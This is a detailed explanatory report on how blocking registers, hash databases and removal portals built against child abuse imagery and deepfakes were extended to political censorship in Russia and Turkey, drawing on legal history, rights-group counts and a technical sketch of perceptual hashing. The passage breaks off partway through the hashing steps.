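# How tools for removing abuse imagery and AI fakes are used for political censorship

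## The removal tools, the regimes, and what counts as repurposing

Most governments require internet companies to take down certain images, and over the past two decades many have built tools to speed up removal. Many of these tools were first built for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images or video of the sexual abuse of children, including AI-generated ones where the law covers them. Legislators later extended or copied them to cover non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person shared or generated without that person's consent. More recently they have added deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Officials in several countries, including Russia, Turkey and India, have also used these tools, or new laws defended as a response to the same harms, against journalism,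 satire and political opposition.

Unlike most other posts, CSAM is illegal in almost any context, so a reviewer can usually decide whether to remove it from the file alone. Whether a post defames a minister, by contrast, depends on whether it is true, who wrote it and whether readers would take it as a joke. A court hearing before removing CSAM would mostly add delay, and every new viewer in that time adds to the harm done to the child in the picture. The authorities also can't publish the list of addresses they block, because it would serve as a directory for people looking for the images.

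These features justify speed and secrecy for one kind of file, but the secrecy tends to extend to others. Turkey's transport ministry refused for years to tell members of parliament how many websites the state had blocked. According to the *EngelliWeb Report*, an annual count by the Freedom of Expression Association, a Turkish rights group, the ministry argued that the figures could lead to "the deciphering of content relating to child pornography". That argument is hard to believe, because a total reveals no addresses. The refusal hid the number of blocked news sites as well as the number of blocked abuse sites. In February 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously that withholding the statistics violated freedom of expression. The association reports that the regulator has still not released them.

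### How the removal tools work

The tools act on internet providers, which carry traffic and can make a site unreachable, and on platforms, which hold users' posts and can delete them. Platforms usually delete posts to keep their safe harbour, a rule that protects them from liability for users' posts as long as they meet set conditions, such as acting on notices. A platform that breaks the conditions may have to answer in court for a post as if it had published it.

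A **blocking register** is an official list of addresses that internet providers must block. Blocking makes a site, page or service unreachable from one country, but the material stays on its server and people elsewhere can still open it. Because internet providers do the blocking, a register works even against a publisher abroad who ignores every order.

A **hash database** is a shared list of codes that platforms use to check uploads for known banned files. Each code, or hash, is a short string computed from a file. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image. Companies that use the list receive only the codes, not the pictures, so their staff cannot tell from an entry what it will remove.

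A **removal deadline** is the time a platform has to take content down after an order or notice before it faces a penalty. In Turkey, large foreign platforms have four hours to carry out a court order and risk slowed traffic and a ban on selling advertisements if they fail to comply, according to *Discipline and punish*, a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW. A shorter deadline leaves less time to check whether the order is lawful.

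A **request portal** is a government system that officials use to send removal notices to platforms. India's is called Sahyog. One portal can connect many offices to many companies, so officials can fill out a form to send a notice that once required a letter and a legal department.

Generative AI strained this arrangement because hash databases catch only copies. They work when offenders share the same files for years, but an image generator makes a new file each time. That file won't match any list until someone finds it, judges it and adds its hash. As fakes multiply, removal depends more on complaints, deadlines and portals, which don't require an earlier copy.

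Fast removal was safe for CSAM because the files needed almost no judgement, but deepfakes of adults need more. A fake nude of a politician is abuse, a fake video of the same politician dancing on a sinking ship is probably satire, and a fake confession could be fraud or parody depending on how it circulates. Someone has to make these distinctions within a system designed for CSAM.

### Which states are hybrid regimes

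Who does the judging matters more in some states than in others. A hybrid regime is a state that holds contested elections but tilts them through control of media, courts or police. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way gave the best-known account of such states in 2002, calling them "competitive authoritarian". In their description, opposition parties campaign and sometimes win, but incumbents abuse state power so heavily that the contest is unfair. They identified four areas where the two sides compete: elections, the legislature, the courts and the media. Removal orders affect the last two, because they restrict what the media can show and stand unless a court overturns them.

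Most of the regime labels in current use come from two yearly indices. The V-Dem Institute sorts countries into four types, from liberal democracy down to closed autocracy. Its nearest equivalent to a hybrid regime is "electoral autocracy", which Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2026) defines as a system where citizens vote in multi-party elections but lack freedoms, such as expression or association, that would make those elections meaningful. The Economist Intelligence Unit scores countries from 0 to 10 and calls those between about 4 and 6 "hybrid regimes". The category above is "flawed democracies", which hold fair elections but have marked weaknesses elsewhere, and the category below is authoritarian states.

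The V-Dem labels and scores in the table describe the end of 2025 and come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The other columns follow EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026). The EIU ranks for Malaysia and Indonesia come from BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking* (2026), and those for Turkey and Russia come from a news report, *Armenia tops Economist regional democracy index* (2026).

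| Country | Regime type, Nord and colleagues | Liberal democracy score (0 to 1) | Regime type, EIU | Rank of 167, EIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 0.06 | Authoritarian | 148 |
| Turkey | Electoral autocracy | 0.11 | Hybrid regime | 102 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 | Flawed democracy | 47 |
| Indonesia | Electoral autocracy, grey zone | 0.30 | Flawed democracy | 60 |
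| Malaysia | Electoral democracy, grey zone | 0.36 | Flawed democracy | 42 |

Only Turkey is in the middle category of both, and only narrowly. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey neared authoritarianism as democratic decline continued in 2024* noted that Turkey ranked three places above the authoritarian group in the previous edition.

The real disagreement between V-Dem and EIU is over India. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, V-Dem placed India in the uncertain zone around the democratic threshold in 2015 and classed it as clearly an electoral autocracy by 2019. EIU gave India 6.96 for 2025, down 0.33 in one year but still almost a full point above the hybrid band. Part of the gap probably comes from how the indices are built. EIU averages five categories, including political participation and political culture, so high marks for voting can offset low marks for liberties,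 whereas V-Dem's classification depends on whether elections come with enough freedom to be meaningful. The two are closer on liberties than their labels suggest, since EIU ranks India's fall in civil liberties between 2011 and 2025 as the sixth largest in the world.

Regime labels can mean little near the boundary between categories, as Indonesia and Malaysia show. On V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, Indonesia scores 0.46 and Malaysia 0.50, each with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, yet Indonesia counts as an autocracy and Malaysia as a democracy. Nord and colleagues mark both as "grey zone" cases for this reason. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between categories arbitrary.

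Some of the five also fit the hybrid label poorly over time. Indonesia has never scored low enough to be a hybrid regime in the Economist index, which began in 2006. Malaysia did so only in that first edition, although Levitsky and Way counted it among their cases, and its long-ruling coalition lost power at an election in 2018. Russia fell below the index's hybrid band in 2011, the year before it set up its blocking register, and Nord and colleagues treat its slide as finished because it is already a stable autocracy. The hybrid label is too generous for Russia today, but the country belongs in the comparison because it built its removal system while the last competitive features of its politics were disappearing.

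V-Dem's regime types rest partly on ratings of free expression, so a country can be classed as an "electoral autocracy" in part because it censors. Using that label to explain its censorship is therefore close to circular. The labels are useful for choosing cases, but explaining why a country censors requires evidence on courts, laws and particular orders.

### What counts as repurposing

Repurposing means using a tool built for one kind of harm against speech outside that harm, whether by new law, broad interpretation or selective use. The idea owes most to the American law professor Danielle Citron, who called it "censorship creep" and wrote about terrorist and hateful content in Europe. Her 2017 policy paper for the Cato Institute describes how, after the attacks of late 2015, European Union regulators warned technology companies to expect very large fines and possibly criminal penalties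 unless they removed extremist material swiftly. Under this pressure, the companies promised to respond to reports of hate speech within 24 hours and announced a shared database of hashed extremist images, a method they already used for CSAM.

Citron (2018), in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*, argued that these changes came from government pressure rather than the market, and that they would spread beyond their original limits. Two of her reasons apply directly to abuse imagery and fakes. According to AcaWiki's *Extremist Speech and Compelled Conformity*, which summarises an earlier draft, vague definitions invite governments to include whatever they dislike, and a standing system such as a hash database encourages further takedowns. By 2017 European lawmakers were already pressing companies to ban "fake news" too. Citron also argued that a local court can order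 a platform to block material only within the court's jurisdiction, but a company's terms of service apply everywhere, so an entry in a shared blacklist may remove a post worldwide.

The governments she described were mostly democracies that pressured foreign companies without passing a law. A hybrid regime can do the same, but it can also pass laws with little resistance, so the idea needs to be broadened. Repurposing takes at least four forms, which differ in what changes. The examples are invented.

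- **The law adds a category.** Parliament sets up a register for child abuse sites, then amends the act to cover "calls to unlawful assembly", and an announcement of a protest march goes on the list.
- **Officials read an existing category broadly.** A ban on sexual deepfakes stays exactly as written, and a regulator applies it to a cartoon of the finance minister in bed with a banker.
- **More officials gain access.** A portal built for one child-protection unit opens to every district police station, and a local chief uses it against a video of potholes.
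- **A new political power is presented as protection from abuse.** A "Safe Childhood Act" allows the interior minister to shut down any messaging app for 30 days, and the minister first uses it on election night.

The form of repurposing matters because each leaves evidence in a different place. An added category appears in the published law. A broad reading shows up only in individual orders, which the secrecy that suits CSAM may keep from view. Officials can widen access through an internal circular without changing the law. A new power presented as protection may share only a justification with the older tools, so it is the loosest case, and critics can too easily stretch it to cover any child-safety law they dislike. Some of these laws are also legal transplants, meaning rules or institutions copied from one country's law into another's. The copying country adopts the wording without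 the courts that kept it narrow in the original country.

Evidence of repurposing has to show that the same legal provision, authority or technical channel used to protect children was also used against public criticism. Showing that a government both protects children and censors its critics is not enough. Total numbers of blocked sites rarely show this connection. For example, the Freedom of Expression Association counted 232,441 domain names newly blocked in Turkey in 2025, but 122,856 of them were gambling and betting sites blocked by the telecommunications regulator.

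According to OSW, Turkey's 2007 internet law permits blocking for child sexual exploitation, gambling, insults to the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and threats to public security. The telecommunications regulator is its main enforcer. After Istanbul's opposition mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, was arrested in March 2025, the platform X reported that the authorities had demanded restrictions on more than 700 accounts. Many of the accounts blocked at the time belonged to journalists, activists and student groups covering the protests. The case links one law and one regulator to the removal of both child-abuse material and political content. But the orders cited national security and public order, so they do not show officials stretching the child-abuse ground.

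In 2024, the government blocked the game platform Roblox and the amateur fiction site Wattpad to protect children from moral corruption. Blocking all of Wattpad on that ground is a very broad reading of child protection, though nothing OSW reports about the two blocks points to a political target.

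## Regulator-run blocking in Russia and Turkey

Russia and Turkey leave most blocking to their telecommunications regulators, Roskomnadzor and the Information and Communication Technologies Authority (BTK), which can act without asking a judge first. Both governments began with a short list of harms that included child sexual abuse, and now use the same regulators and internet providers to cut off opposition news.

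### How a block works

Russia's first blocking procedure, which had five steps, took effect on 1 November 2012. The telecoms lawyer Natalia Ivaschenko described it that month in *Blacklist of Sites Is Already a Reality*.

1. Someone reports a page, for example through a form on the register's website. Within 24 hours Roskomnadzor passes the report to the responsible agency, which in 2012 was the drug control service for drugs and the consumer watchdog for suicide. Roskomnadzor judged other material itself.
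2. The agency has another 24 hours to decide whether the material is prohibited. If it is, Roskomnadzor enters the address in the register, at most three days after the first report.
3. Roskomnadzor notifies the hosting company, which runs the server. The host, rather than the regulator, has to tell the site's owner.
4. The owner and the host have three days to delete the page or close access to it.
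5. If neither acts, the site's network address goes on the list for internet providers. They have to check the register for updates every day and cut access within 24 hours.

The media law scholar Andrei Richter noted in *New Rules for Internet* (2012) that a provider that ignores the register can lose its licence. If the owner deletes the page or a court overturns the decision, Roskomnadzor has three days to remove the entry. Owners, hosts and providers can appeal to a court within three months, according to *Unified Register*, Roskomnadzor's official page for the list. In the child-protection categories, a judge reviews a case only if one of these parties appeals.

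The 2012 rules did not tell providers how to block, and each method removes a different amount of material. The crudest is to drop all traffic to a server's network address, the number that identifies it on the internet. Many small websites can share one server, so this blocks all of them. A provider can also interfere with the domain name system, the directory that turns a name such as example.org into a network address. Customers then get no answer or a false one, and cannot reach any page under that name. OONI, a project that collects network tests from volunteers, recorded this method in Turkey in 2025. According to its report *Throttling of Social Media in Türkiye During Protests*, the provider TurkNet answered requests for YouTube's address with one associated with censorship.

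Traffic inspection is more precise. Special equipment reads the data passing through the network and drops anything going to a particular page or service. The equipment was expensive, and in 2012 many Russian providers did not have it. Encryption has since made inspection less precise, because a provider can usually see which site a customer visits over an encrypted connection but not which page.

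Providers block lawful pages along with unlawful ones, and they have little reason to avoid this because they risk their licences if they block too little and at most a customer complaint if they block too much. Some told Russian courts that they could block a page only by blocking the whole site. The courts generally rejected this and held that the providers had to restrict access anyway, Ivaschenko wrote.

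On the day Russia's parliament passed the law, the communications minister, Nikolai Nikiforov, warned that whole platforms could be blocked over a single case (Rachel Nielsen, *Internet Restriction Bill Flies Through Duma*, The Moscow Times, 2012). Two months later, the group drafting the detailed rules supported blocking entire sites by domain name and network address, despite objections from companies including the search engine Yandex (Nielsen, *Working Group Supports Closing Entire Websites*, 2012). Officials also wanted to classify part of the register of blocked sites. When it opened, foreign companies, including Google's Russian office, could not see it even if their own pages were on it (The Moscow Times, *Internet Blacklist Off-Limits to Foreign Firms*, 2012).

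Turkish authorities have caused similar damage on a larger scale, because they have started to block the services that other sites run on. *Digital Lockdown* (Akdeniz and Güven, 2026), the latest of the Freedom of Expression Association's annual EngelliWeb reports, describes several cases from 2025. In February BTK blocked netlify.app, which many developers use to publish web projects, citing illegal betting. In September the National Lottery Administration blocked a domain belonging to Amazon's live-video service on the same ground, which interrupted broadcasts on platforms that rely on it, including Kick. In December a judge blocked all of Armut, a large marketplace for services, over one advertisement for an unauthorised ambulance. The court lifted that block five days later, after an objection, because the offending page could have been blocked on its own.

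The European Court of Human Rights has criticised excessive blocking of this kind in a case against Russia. Nothing in these Turkish examples suggests a political motive, but they matter for political speech because a regulator that routinely blocks whole services for one fault can do the same to a news site and present it as ordinary practice.

### The independent operator that never took over

The idea for Russia's register came from the League for a Safe Internet, whose director, Denis Davydov, proposed that a non-governmental organisation manage it to avoid "excessive state control", according to *Russian bill creates blacklist of websites* (2012), an article by the European digital rights group EDRi. The League also wanted the register to list only the addresses of individual pages, which would have ruled out blocking by domain or network address. But the Duma, the lower house of parliament,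 widened the register's reach, and EDRi already expected Roskomnadzor to run it.

The bill as passed let a body that the government would authorise choose the register's operator, according to *Russia's State Duma takes first step towards Internet censorship* (2012), a report by the Ukrainian human rights group KHPG. In September 2012 Nikiforov told the newspaper Kommersant that Roskomnadzor would administer the register. The government's October rules still allowed a private operator that met certain criteria, but Roskomnadzor kept the job.

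By early 2013 the ministry accepted only the blocking procedure that Roskomnadzor ran. When the League started its own filtering experiment, Nikiforov replied that there was "only one legitimate procedure", Index on Censorship (2013) reported. He added that providers that went beyond it violated their subscribers' rights.

It is hard to say whether an independent operator would have been more restrained. *A Harmful Law Against the Internet*, an opinion piece in The Moscow Times, described the League's leaders as close to government structures. Davydov also defended the bill against the president's human rights council by comparing the state to a parent who may limit what a child sees. Listing only individual pages, as proposed, would probably have made more difference than the choice of operator, since it would have spared lawful pages whoever ran the list.

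The League now helps to fill the list. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political persecution, reports in *Internet blocks as a tool of political censorship* (2022) that most of the public's requests for blocks come from the League and from volunteer groups of "cyber guards" and "cyber Cossacks". One such project, which belongs to the ruling party's youth wing, reportedly keeps a "board of honour" showing how many complaints its members have sent and how many sites went down as a result.

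### From child protection to calls for protest

Law 139-FZ, which created the register, passed in July 2012 as an amendment to a statute on protecting children from harmful information. All four parties in the Duma introduced it. An early version would have let officials ban anything they considered dangerous to children. After protests from internet companies and a 24-hour shutdown of Russian-language Wikipedia, deputies limited what officials could list without a court order to child sexual abuse material and content about drugs or suicide.

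They left in one clause unrelated to children, which allowed the register to include any information that a court had declared illegal. Richter expected this to bring in breaches of advertising, copyright and personal data law, and OVD-Info points out that the clause covered material that courts had labelled extremist. The register was therefore a general blocking list from its first day, although adding material under this clause still required a court ruling.

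Law 398-FZ, signed in December 2013 and known as the Lugovoi law after a member of parliament who promoted it, let officials block political material without a judge. Under Article 15.3, which it added to the law on information, the Prosecutor General or a deputy can have Roskomnadzor block calls to mass riots, extremist activity or public events that lack official permission. This last category can include peaceful rallies. Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko (2019), in *Follow-up to the Comparative Study on Blocking, Filtering and Take-down*, a study for the Council of Europe, warned that the wording allowed officials to remove information about peaceful protests.

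Damir Gainutdinov, a lawyer with the Agora human rights group, told OVD-Info that in cases about drugs, suicide or pornography the authorities notify the site's owner, wait a day and list the site only if the material is still there. Under the new procedure, when prosecutors ask for a block, for example over an announcement of a rally, the site goes down first and the owner hears about it later. The original law did not oblige prosecutors to give the owner a reason.

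Roskomnadzor used the power against the opposition within months. In March 2014 it blocked the news sites Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and Yezhednevny Zhurnal, and the blog of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The SOVA Center, a Russian group that monitors the use of anti-extremism laws, found that the first fifteen targets also included Islamist sites and pages about a march for Siberian self-government. The radio station Echo of Moscow had republished Navalny's blog, and its entire website went down for a while.

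Officials changed their reason for blocking Navalny's blog. Roskomnadzor first announced that the blog broke the terms of his house arrest, which barred him from using the internet, although his wife and colleagues were writing the posts. Breaking house arrest was not a legal ground for putting a site on the blocklist. Some weeks later the Prosecutor General's Office cited a ground the law did allow, calls to unauthorised gatherings, but said the calls were in a supporters' group on the social network VKontakte. That group was still online that day, although the blog was blocked. In court, prosecutors relied on two posts that invited readers to support defendants in a political trial. They argued that the law did not require them to name particular pages, and in July the Moscow City Court upheld the block on the whole blog.

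Parliament went on adding grounds. The table follows OVD-Info's history of the legislation and lists the main changes that affect political speech.

| Year | Law | What officials can block without a court | Who asks for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 139-FZ | Child sexual abuse material, drug information, suicide methods | Specialist agencies, Roskomnadzor |
| 2013 | 398-FZ | Calls to riots, "extremist" activity or unsanctioned gatherings | Prosecutor General or a deputy |
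| 2017 | 327-FZ | Material from foreign organisations the state has declared "undesirable" | Prosecutor General or a deputy |
| 2019 | 31-FZ | "Unreliable socially significant information" in online media | Prosecutor General or a deputy |
| 2019 | 30-FZ | Indecent disrespect for the state, its symbols or its authorities | Prosecutor General or a deputy |
| 2021 | 43-FZ | Campaign material that breaks election law | Election commissions |

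OVD-Info concludes that a ban meant to protect children gradually became a multi-purpose tool for restricting freedoms. The sequence of laws supports this, though political sites were not blocked under the child-protection categories. Prosecutors use a separate article against them, and Roskomnadzor keeps a separate register for it. Political blocking kept the same regulator, the providers' duty to obey its list and the habit of blocking without a hearing.

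In one case officials did use a children's clause directly. In 2018 Russia's parliament added incitement of minors to illegal acts to the original child-protection register, the same list that covers abuse imagery. In 2021 investigators used that wording to prosecute rather than to block, opening a criminal case against Leonid Volkov, a Navalny ally who had called on people to attend unauthorised rallies.

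### Central filtering and the war

Until 2019 Roskomnadzor depended on hundreds of providers to carry out its orders, and determined services could evade the blocks. Zello, a voice messenger popular with truck drivers protesting against a road toll, got around its block by moving between rented servers. Roskomnadzor responded by blocking 36 servers, 26 of them Amazon's, and later blocked Google servers too. In a letter to providers, it described blocking whole ranges of IP addresses as an "experiment". In 2018 a court ordered the messenger Telegram blocked, which had refused to give the security services access to encrypted messages, but many Russians could still use it a year later.

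Russia's 2019 "sovereign internet" law requires providers to install state-supplied equipment that inspects traffic. Roskomnadzor can send instructions directly to this equipment, so it no longer has to rely on providers to block content. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, described the resulting blocks as extra-judicial and opaque to third parties. Roskomnadzor said the equipment covered all mobile connections and half of fixed connections by the end of 2020. In 2021 the authorities used it to slow down Twitter.

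Inspection equipment could in principle reduce collateral damage by targeting one service without affecting its neighbours, but it also lets the state act without any provider's cooperation. Researchers at Censored Planet, a censorship-measurement project, argued that Russia had disproved the belief that large-scale censorship was impractical on a decentralised network. Artem Kozlyuk, who heads the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, disagreed and told a meeting in February 2022 that banned information would always find another channel. Telegram's survival supports Kozlyuk's view where determined users are concerned. Other people often stop visiting a site that loads slowly or only through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's destination from the provider.

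Blocking grew quickly over this period, but most blocks had little to do with politics. Roskomsvoboda counted 261 blocked resources in 2012. In 2021 it counted 63,554 blocked at the request of courts and another 8,421 at the request of Roskomnadzor. The tax service, which polices online gambling, accounted for more blocks than any other agency. Gainutdinov described one district prosecutor's office that specialised in electric fishing rods and another in devices for cheating electricity meters. Kozlyuk suspected that some agencies had monthly targets. OVD-Info's experts distinguish this routine work from "targeted" blocks of particular opposition groups, which make up a small percentage of the total and appear to follow decisions at the top.

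That balance changed when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. By 5 May Roskomsvoboda had counted more than 3,000 sites blocked over publications about the war, most of them immediately and without a court order. Roskomnadzor's figure was about 120,000 resources, which probably includes individual pages and posts. The authorities applied the law on false information broadly. Two weeks before the invasion, they used it to block an article about food shortages in an Arctic village on Taiga.info, a Siberian news site. Agora's lawyers got that decision reversed, but two weeks later the authorities used the same law to block the whole site over its coverage of the war.

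By 2024 the prosecutors' list covered more than calls to riot. Roskomnadzor's official page for the list, *The Unified Register*, also includes "unreliable" information about the armed forces, anything meant to discredit them, calls for sanctions, election material and religious donation drives that break the rules. Providers can download the addresses from Roskomnadzor automatically at any hour. A separate ban on publishing information about how to get around the blocks took effect in March 2024.

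Counting blocks has become harder since then. OVD-Info's detailed figures end in May 2022, and the newer methods may leave no trace in a register. *Internet censorship and freedom of religion or belief*, a survey by the religious freedom news service Forum 18, found that most blocked religious sites still appear in the searchable register, which implies that others do not. Shutdowns are even harder to count. WhatsApp and Telegram reportedly stopped working in two regions during protests in January 2024. By early 2026 the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which Navalny founded, was accusing officials of cutting off the internet across entire regions for political reasons and of building state platforms that monitor their users. The foundation is a party to the conflict and gave no figures. A total for 2026 based on the register alone would miss much of what Russians cannot reach.

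Russian officials have justified blocking differently at each stage. In 2012 they cited the protection of children, and President Vladimir Putin told the upper house that such measures should not restrict internet freedom. The explanatory note to the 2019 law instead cited the aggressive character of American cybersecurity strategy. Officials have also rejected the word censorship. In 2016 the head of Roskomnadzor, Alexander Zharov, argued that censorship means reviewing material before publication, whereas the agency only reacts afterwards. Russia's media law does define censorship partly as prior review, but its definition also covers bans on distributing material, such as blocking.

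### Turkey's two articles

Turkey came to regulator-run blocking differently from Russia. Its Law 5651, in force since May 2007, contains two separate powers, and most confusion about Turkish blocking comes from mixing them up.

The original grounds for blocking under Article 8 included incitement to suicide, sexual abuse of children, drugs, obscenity, prostitution, gambling and insults to the memory of Atatürk. Parliament added illegal betting in 2020 and offences against the national intelligence agency in 2022. A block requires only "sufficient suspicion" of an offence, not a conviction. The president of BTK can order one without a request or a judge's approval.

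This power to act alone was once narrower, and child abuse was one of the reasons for having it. According to the Freedom of Expression Association's *Domain Names, URLs, News Articles and Content Blocked from Access in 2025*, the BTK president could act alone against sites hosted abroad, but against sites hosted in Turkey only in cases of child abuse, prostitution and gambling. The Constitutional Court struck down the power over foreign obscenity sites, but BTK largely kept using it. In October 2022 parliament abolished the distinction between domestic and foreign sites, and the president can now act alone on every offence in the list. The government's stated reason was that it is often difficult to establish where a site is hosted. That is true of much of the internet, but it does not explain why a judge should have no role once the host is known to be in Turkey.

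Article 8/A, added in March 2015, covers national security, public order, public health, crime prevention, and the protection of life and property, which are much harder to define. The Presidency or a ministry asks BTK to act, and BTK orders the block. Providers and platforms then have four hours to comply. Within 24 hours, BTK has to submit the order to a criminal judgeship of peace, a single-judge court that handles urgent measures, and the judge has 48 hours to rule. Prosecutors and police can also apply to these judges directly.

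Article 8/A calls for blocking only the offending page, but allows a block on the whole site where blocking the page alone is technically impossible. Providers usually cannot block a single page on an encrypted site, so the practical choice is between persuading the platform to hide the page and blocking the whole site.

Turkey has come to use Article 8/A both as a child-protection measure and, as the 2025 figures show, as its main instrument against the opposition. The gendarmerie, the rural police force, set up a cybercrime department in 2019 and began asking judges to block betting, obscenity, drug and "terrorist propaganda" pages in bulk. The association studied 339 of the resulting decisions from 2020 to 2024 and concluded that the gendarmerie's targets had widened from betting and obscene sites to political speech on X and TikTok. The 2024 block on Roblox, over alleged child exploitation,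 also rested on Article 8/A. In May 2025 Roblox set up a Turkish company with capital of 35 million lira to meet the legal requirements, but it remained blocked through the end of the year.

### What the Turkish figures show

The Freedom of Expression Association counts the blocks itself because the state does not publish totals. It records blocked domain names, news links, accounts and posts, along with the authority and legal basis for each block when it can find the order. Often it can't find the order, and of 985 X accounts blocked in the spring of 2025, it could trace the decision for only 379. Its totals include only the blocks it could identify, so the real numbers are probably higher.

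By the end of 2025 it had identified 1,505,484 websites and domain names blocked under decisions by 875 institutions and judgeships. Turkish authorities blocked 232,441 of these during 2025, down from a record 314,843 in 2024. BTK's president ordered 196,570 of the year's blocks, or 84.6%, under Article 8. Courts and prosecutors ordered 1,156. According to the Freedom of Expression Association's *Conclusion and General Assessment*, about thirty public bodies can now order or request a block, including the football federation and the tobacco and alcohol department.

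Most of BTK's recent blocks are of gambling sites. The association gives two figures for the betting and gambling sites that BTK blocked in 2025, 122,856 in one chapter and about 137,600 in another, or between 62% and 70% of BTK's Article 8 blocks. In 2024 the share was about 86%. Between late 2019 and 2022, most of BTK's blocks concerned obscenity. Child abuse is a ground for these orders but accounts for less than half of them. When members of parliament ask, the transport ministry gives only percentages by offence, so outsiders can't work out how many blocks each offence accounts for.

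BTK issued about 540 blocking decisions a day in 2025, roughly one per domain. Mistakes are likely at that pace, and the betting category contains several. It included Zynga Poker, which pays out no real money, and a statistics site for players of the video game League of Legends.

Political blocks take a different form. The Freedom of Expression Association's *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651* identifies 179 decisions in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, which together covered more than 6,300 addresses.

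| | Article 8, by BTK's president | Article 8/A |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in 2025 | 196,518 | 179 |
| What they covered | 196,570 websites and domains | More than 6,300 addresses |
| Websites and domains | 196,570 | 145 |
| News items | Not counted separately | 2,118 |
| X accounts | Not counted separately | 995 |
| Average per decision | 1 | About 35 |

The 145 domains amount to about 0.06% of all the domains that Turkish authorities blocked in 2025. The share is tiny partly because the total counts a betting site that exists for a week and a national newspaper as one domain each. The total also excludes orders to remove accounts or posts from large platforms, where criticism tends to appear. The rest of the difference comes from the legal grounds for blocking. A specific law on betting defines the offence, so clerks can process thousands of illegal betting sites. "Public order" has no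 such definition, and the ministries and security forces that ask for these blocks tend to notice threats to the government.

On 19 March 2025, police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, and more than a hundred others, and the authorities slowed X, YouTube, WhatsApp and other services across the city for about 42 hours. On 21 March a judge in Ankara blocked 146 X accounts in a single decision, and the next day another judge blocked 164. By the end of April the association had counted 985 blocked accounts, with about 25.8 million followers in total. They included the accounts of 78 student organisations and 24 women's organisations. Follower counts ranged from zero, for two accounts, to 9.7 million for İmamoğlu's, with a median of 2,310. The association argues that this range suggests the accounts were blocked en masse, without individual assessment. The size of the orders and their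 template wording support this.

The main opposition party also lost a series of websites that promoted a boycott of companies close to the government. A judge blocked the first, boykotyap.com, on 27 March. The organisers moved to a new address, which was blocked on 2 April, and then to a third, which was blocked in May. Besides the association's report, OONI's *Türkiye blocked the opposition campaign Boykotyap amid protests* independently confirms the first block with network tests that detected it from 28 March. Older news sites have been changing addresses in the same way for years. The left-wing site Sendika.org kept adding numbers to its name, and between April and August 2017 judges blocked 48 versions in a row, from sendika14.org to sendika61.org.

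Judges also use Article 8/A against targets outside the opposition. In 2025 these included fortune-telling apps, ticket resellers and more than 34 video chat services. After the Constitutional Court annulled a different article that protected personal reputation, businesspeople and officials began getting content blocked on national security grounds instead. In August 2025 a judge in Edirne blocked 327 news reports and other pages about a businessman whose name had come up in connection with illegal gambling, although the request had complained of harm to personal rights. Other orders targeted 50 posts by the AI chatbot Grok and, over a cartoon, the satirical magazine LeMan. In these cases, much of the blocked or removed content was reporting that embarrassed influential people, whether or not they held office.

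The association is not neutral. Its founders have cases about Article 8/A pending against Turkey at the European Court of Human Rights, and it describes nearly all blocking as censorship, including blocks on illegal gambling. Its counts are still more useful than any official data because they often include the court, date and number of the decision. Where official figures exist, they differ from the association's. The government reported 84,585 betting and gambling sites blocked in 2025, while the association counted more than 153,500 across three institutions. Without the government's list, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from counting different units and how much from omissions.

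### How Turkey justifies the system

The Turkish government has an ordinary law-enforcement case for most of its blocks, because illegal gambling is a crime. The National Lottery Administration stepped up its blocking in July 2025, and in November a presidential circular set out an action plan against illegal gambling. The administration blocked 15,669 domains that year, up from 2,875 in 2024. Few critics object to the aim, and even the association's complaints on this point mainly concern errors, secrecy and the absence of a judge.

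The justification for the political blocks is weaker. Judges have described student groups, feminist associations and trade unions as threats to national security or public order, often in identical wording and without linking a particular post to a particular danger. A government might plausibly fear violence after mass arrests and street protests. That could justify removing a call to attack the police, but it is hard to see how it could justify removing a list of brands to boycott. Judges can give better reasons, as one Ankara decision of September 2025 did when it blocked violent images on the ground of harm to children and explained how those images affected public order.

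Child protection is again the main argument for the newest law, Law 7578, which parliament passed in April 2026. It forbids social networks to serve children under 15 and requires them to verify users' ages. It also cuts the time that platforms with more than ten million daily users have to carry out urgent orders under Article 8/A from four hours to one, and requires them to stop blocked material from reappearing. Platforms that fail to comply can be fined up to 3% of global turnover and slowed by up to 90%. Both sets of provisions were due to take effect on 1 November 2026.

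The association argues that the age check will in practice link every account to a citizen's identity number through the state's online services portal, and so end anonymous criticism. The act does not explicitly require this, and platforms could verify age in other ways. The effect on anonymity therefore depends on which method BTK accepts. The effect of the one-hour rule does not depend on further interpretation, because the rule applies to the same kind of order that judges used against İmamoğlu's supporters the year before.

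## Hash databases and how their contents widen

Turkey's Law 7578 requires large platforms to stop blocked material from reappearing. In practice this means checking new uploads against what a platform has already removed, usually with a hash database. Companies used this method long before the law. YouTube began matching uploads against copyrighted video in 2007, and Microsoft deployed PhotoDNA, a program for finding known CSAM, in 2009.

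Matching has worked well against CSAM. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of such material in the United States, received just over 100,000 reports in 2010 and over 20 million in 2020. The center considers matching tools a major reason for the rise, according to Hany Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021). Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, helped develop PhotoDNA and is one of the method's main defenders.

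### How matching works

The average hash is the simplest perceptual hash in common use. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper by the British communications regulator, explains how to compute one. Matching an upload takes five steps.

1. The program shrinks the image to 8 by 8 pixels and turns it grey. This leaves 64 numbers, from 0 for black to 255 for white.
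2. It calculates the average of the 64 numbers.
3. It writes a 1 for each pixel brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others. The resulting 64 bits are the hash.
4. It compares this hash with each entry on the list and counts the positions where the bits differ. This count is called the Hamming distance.
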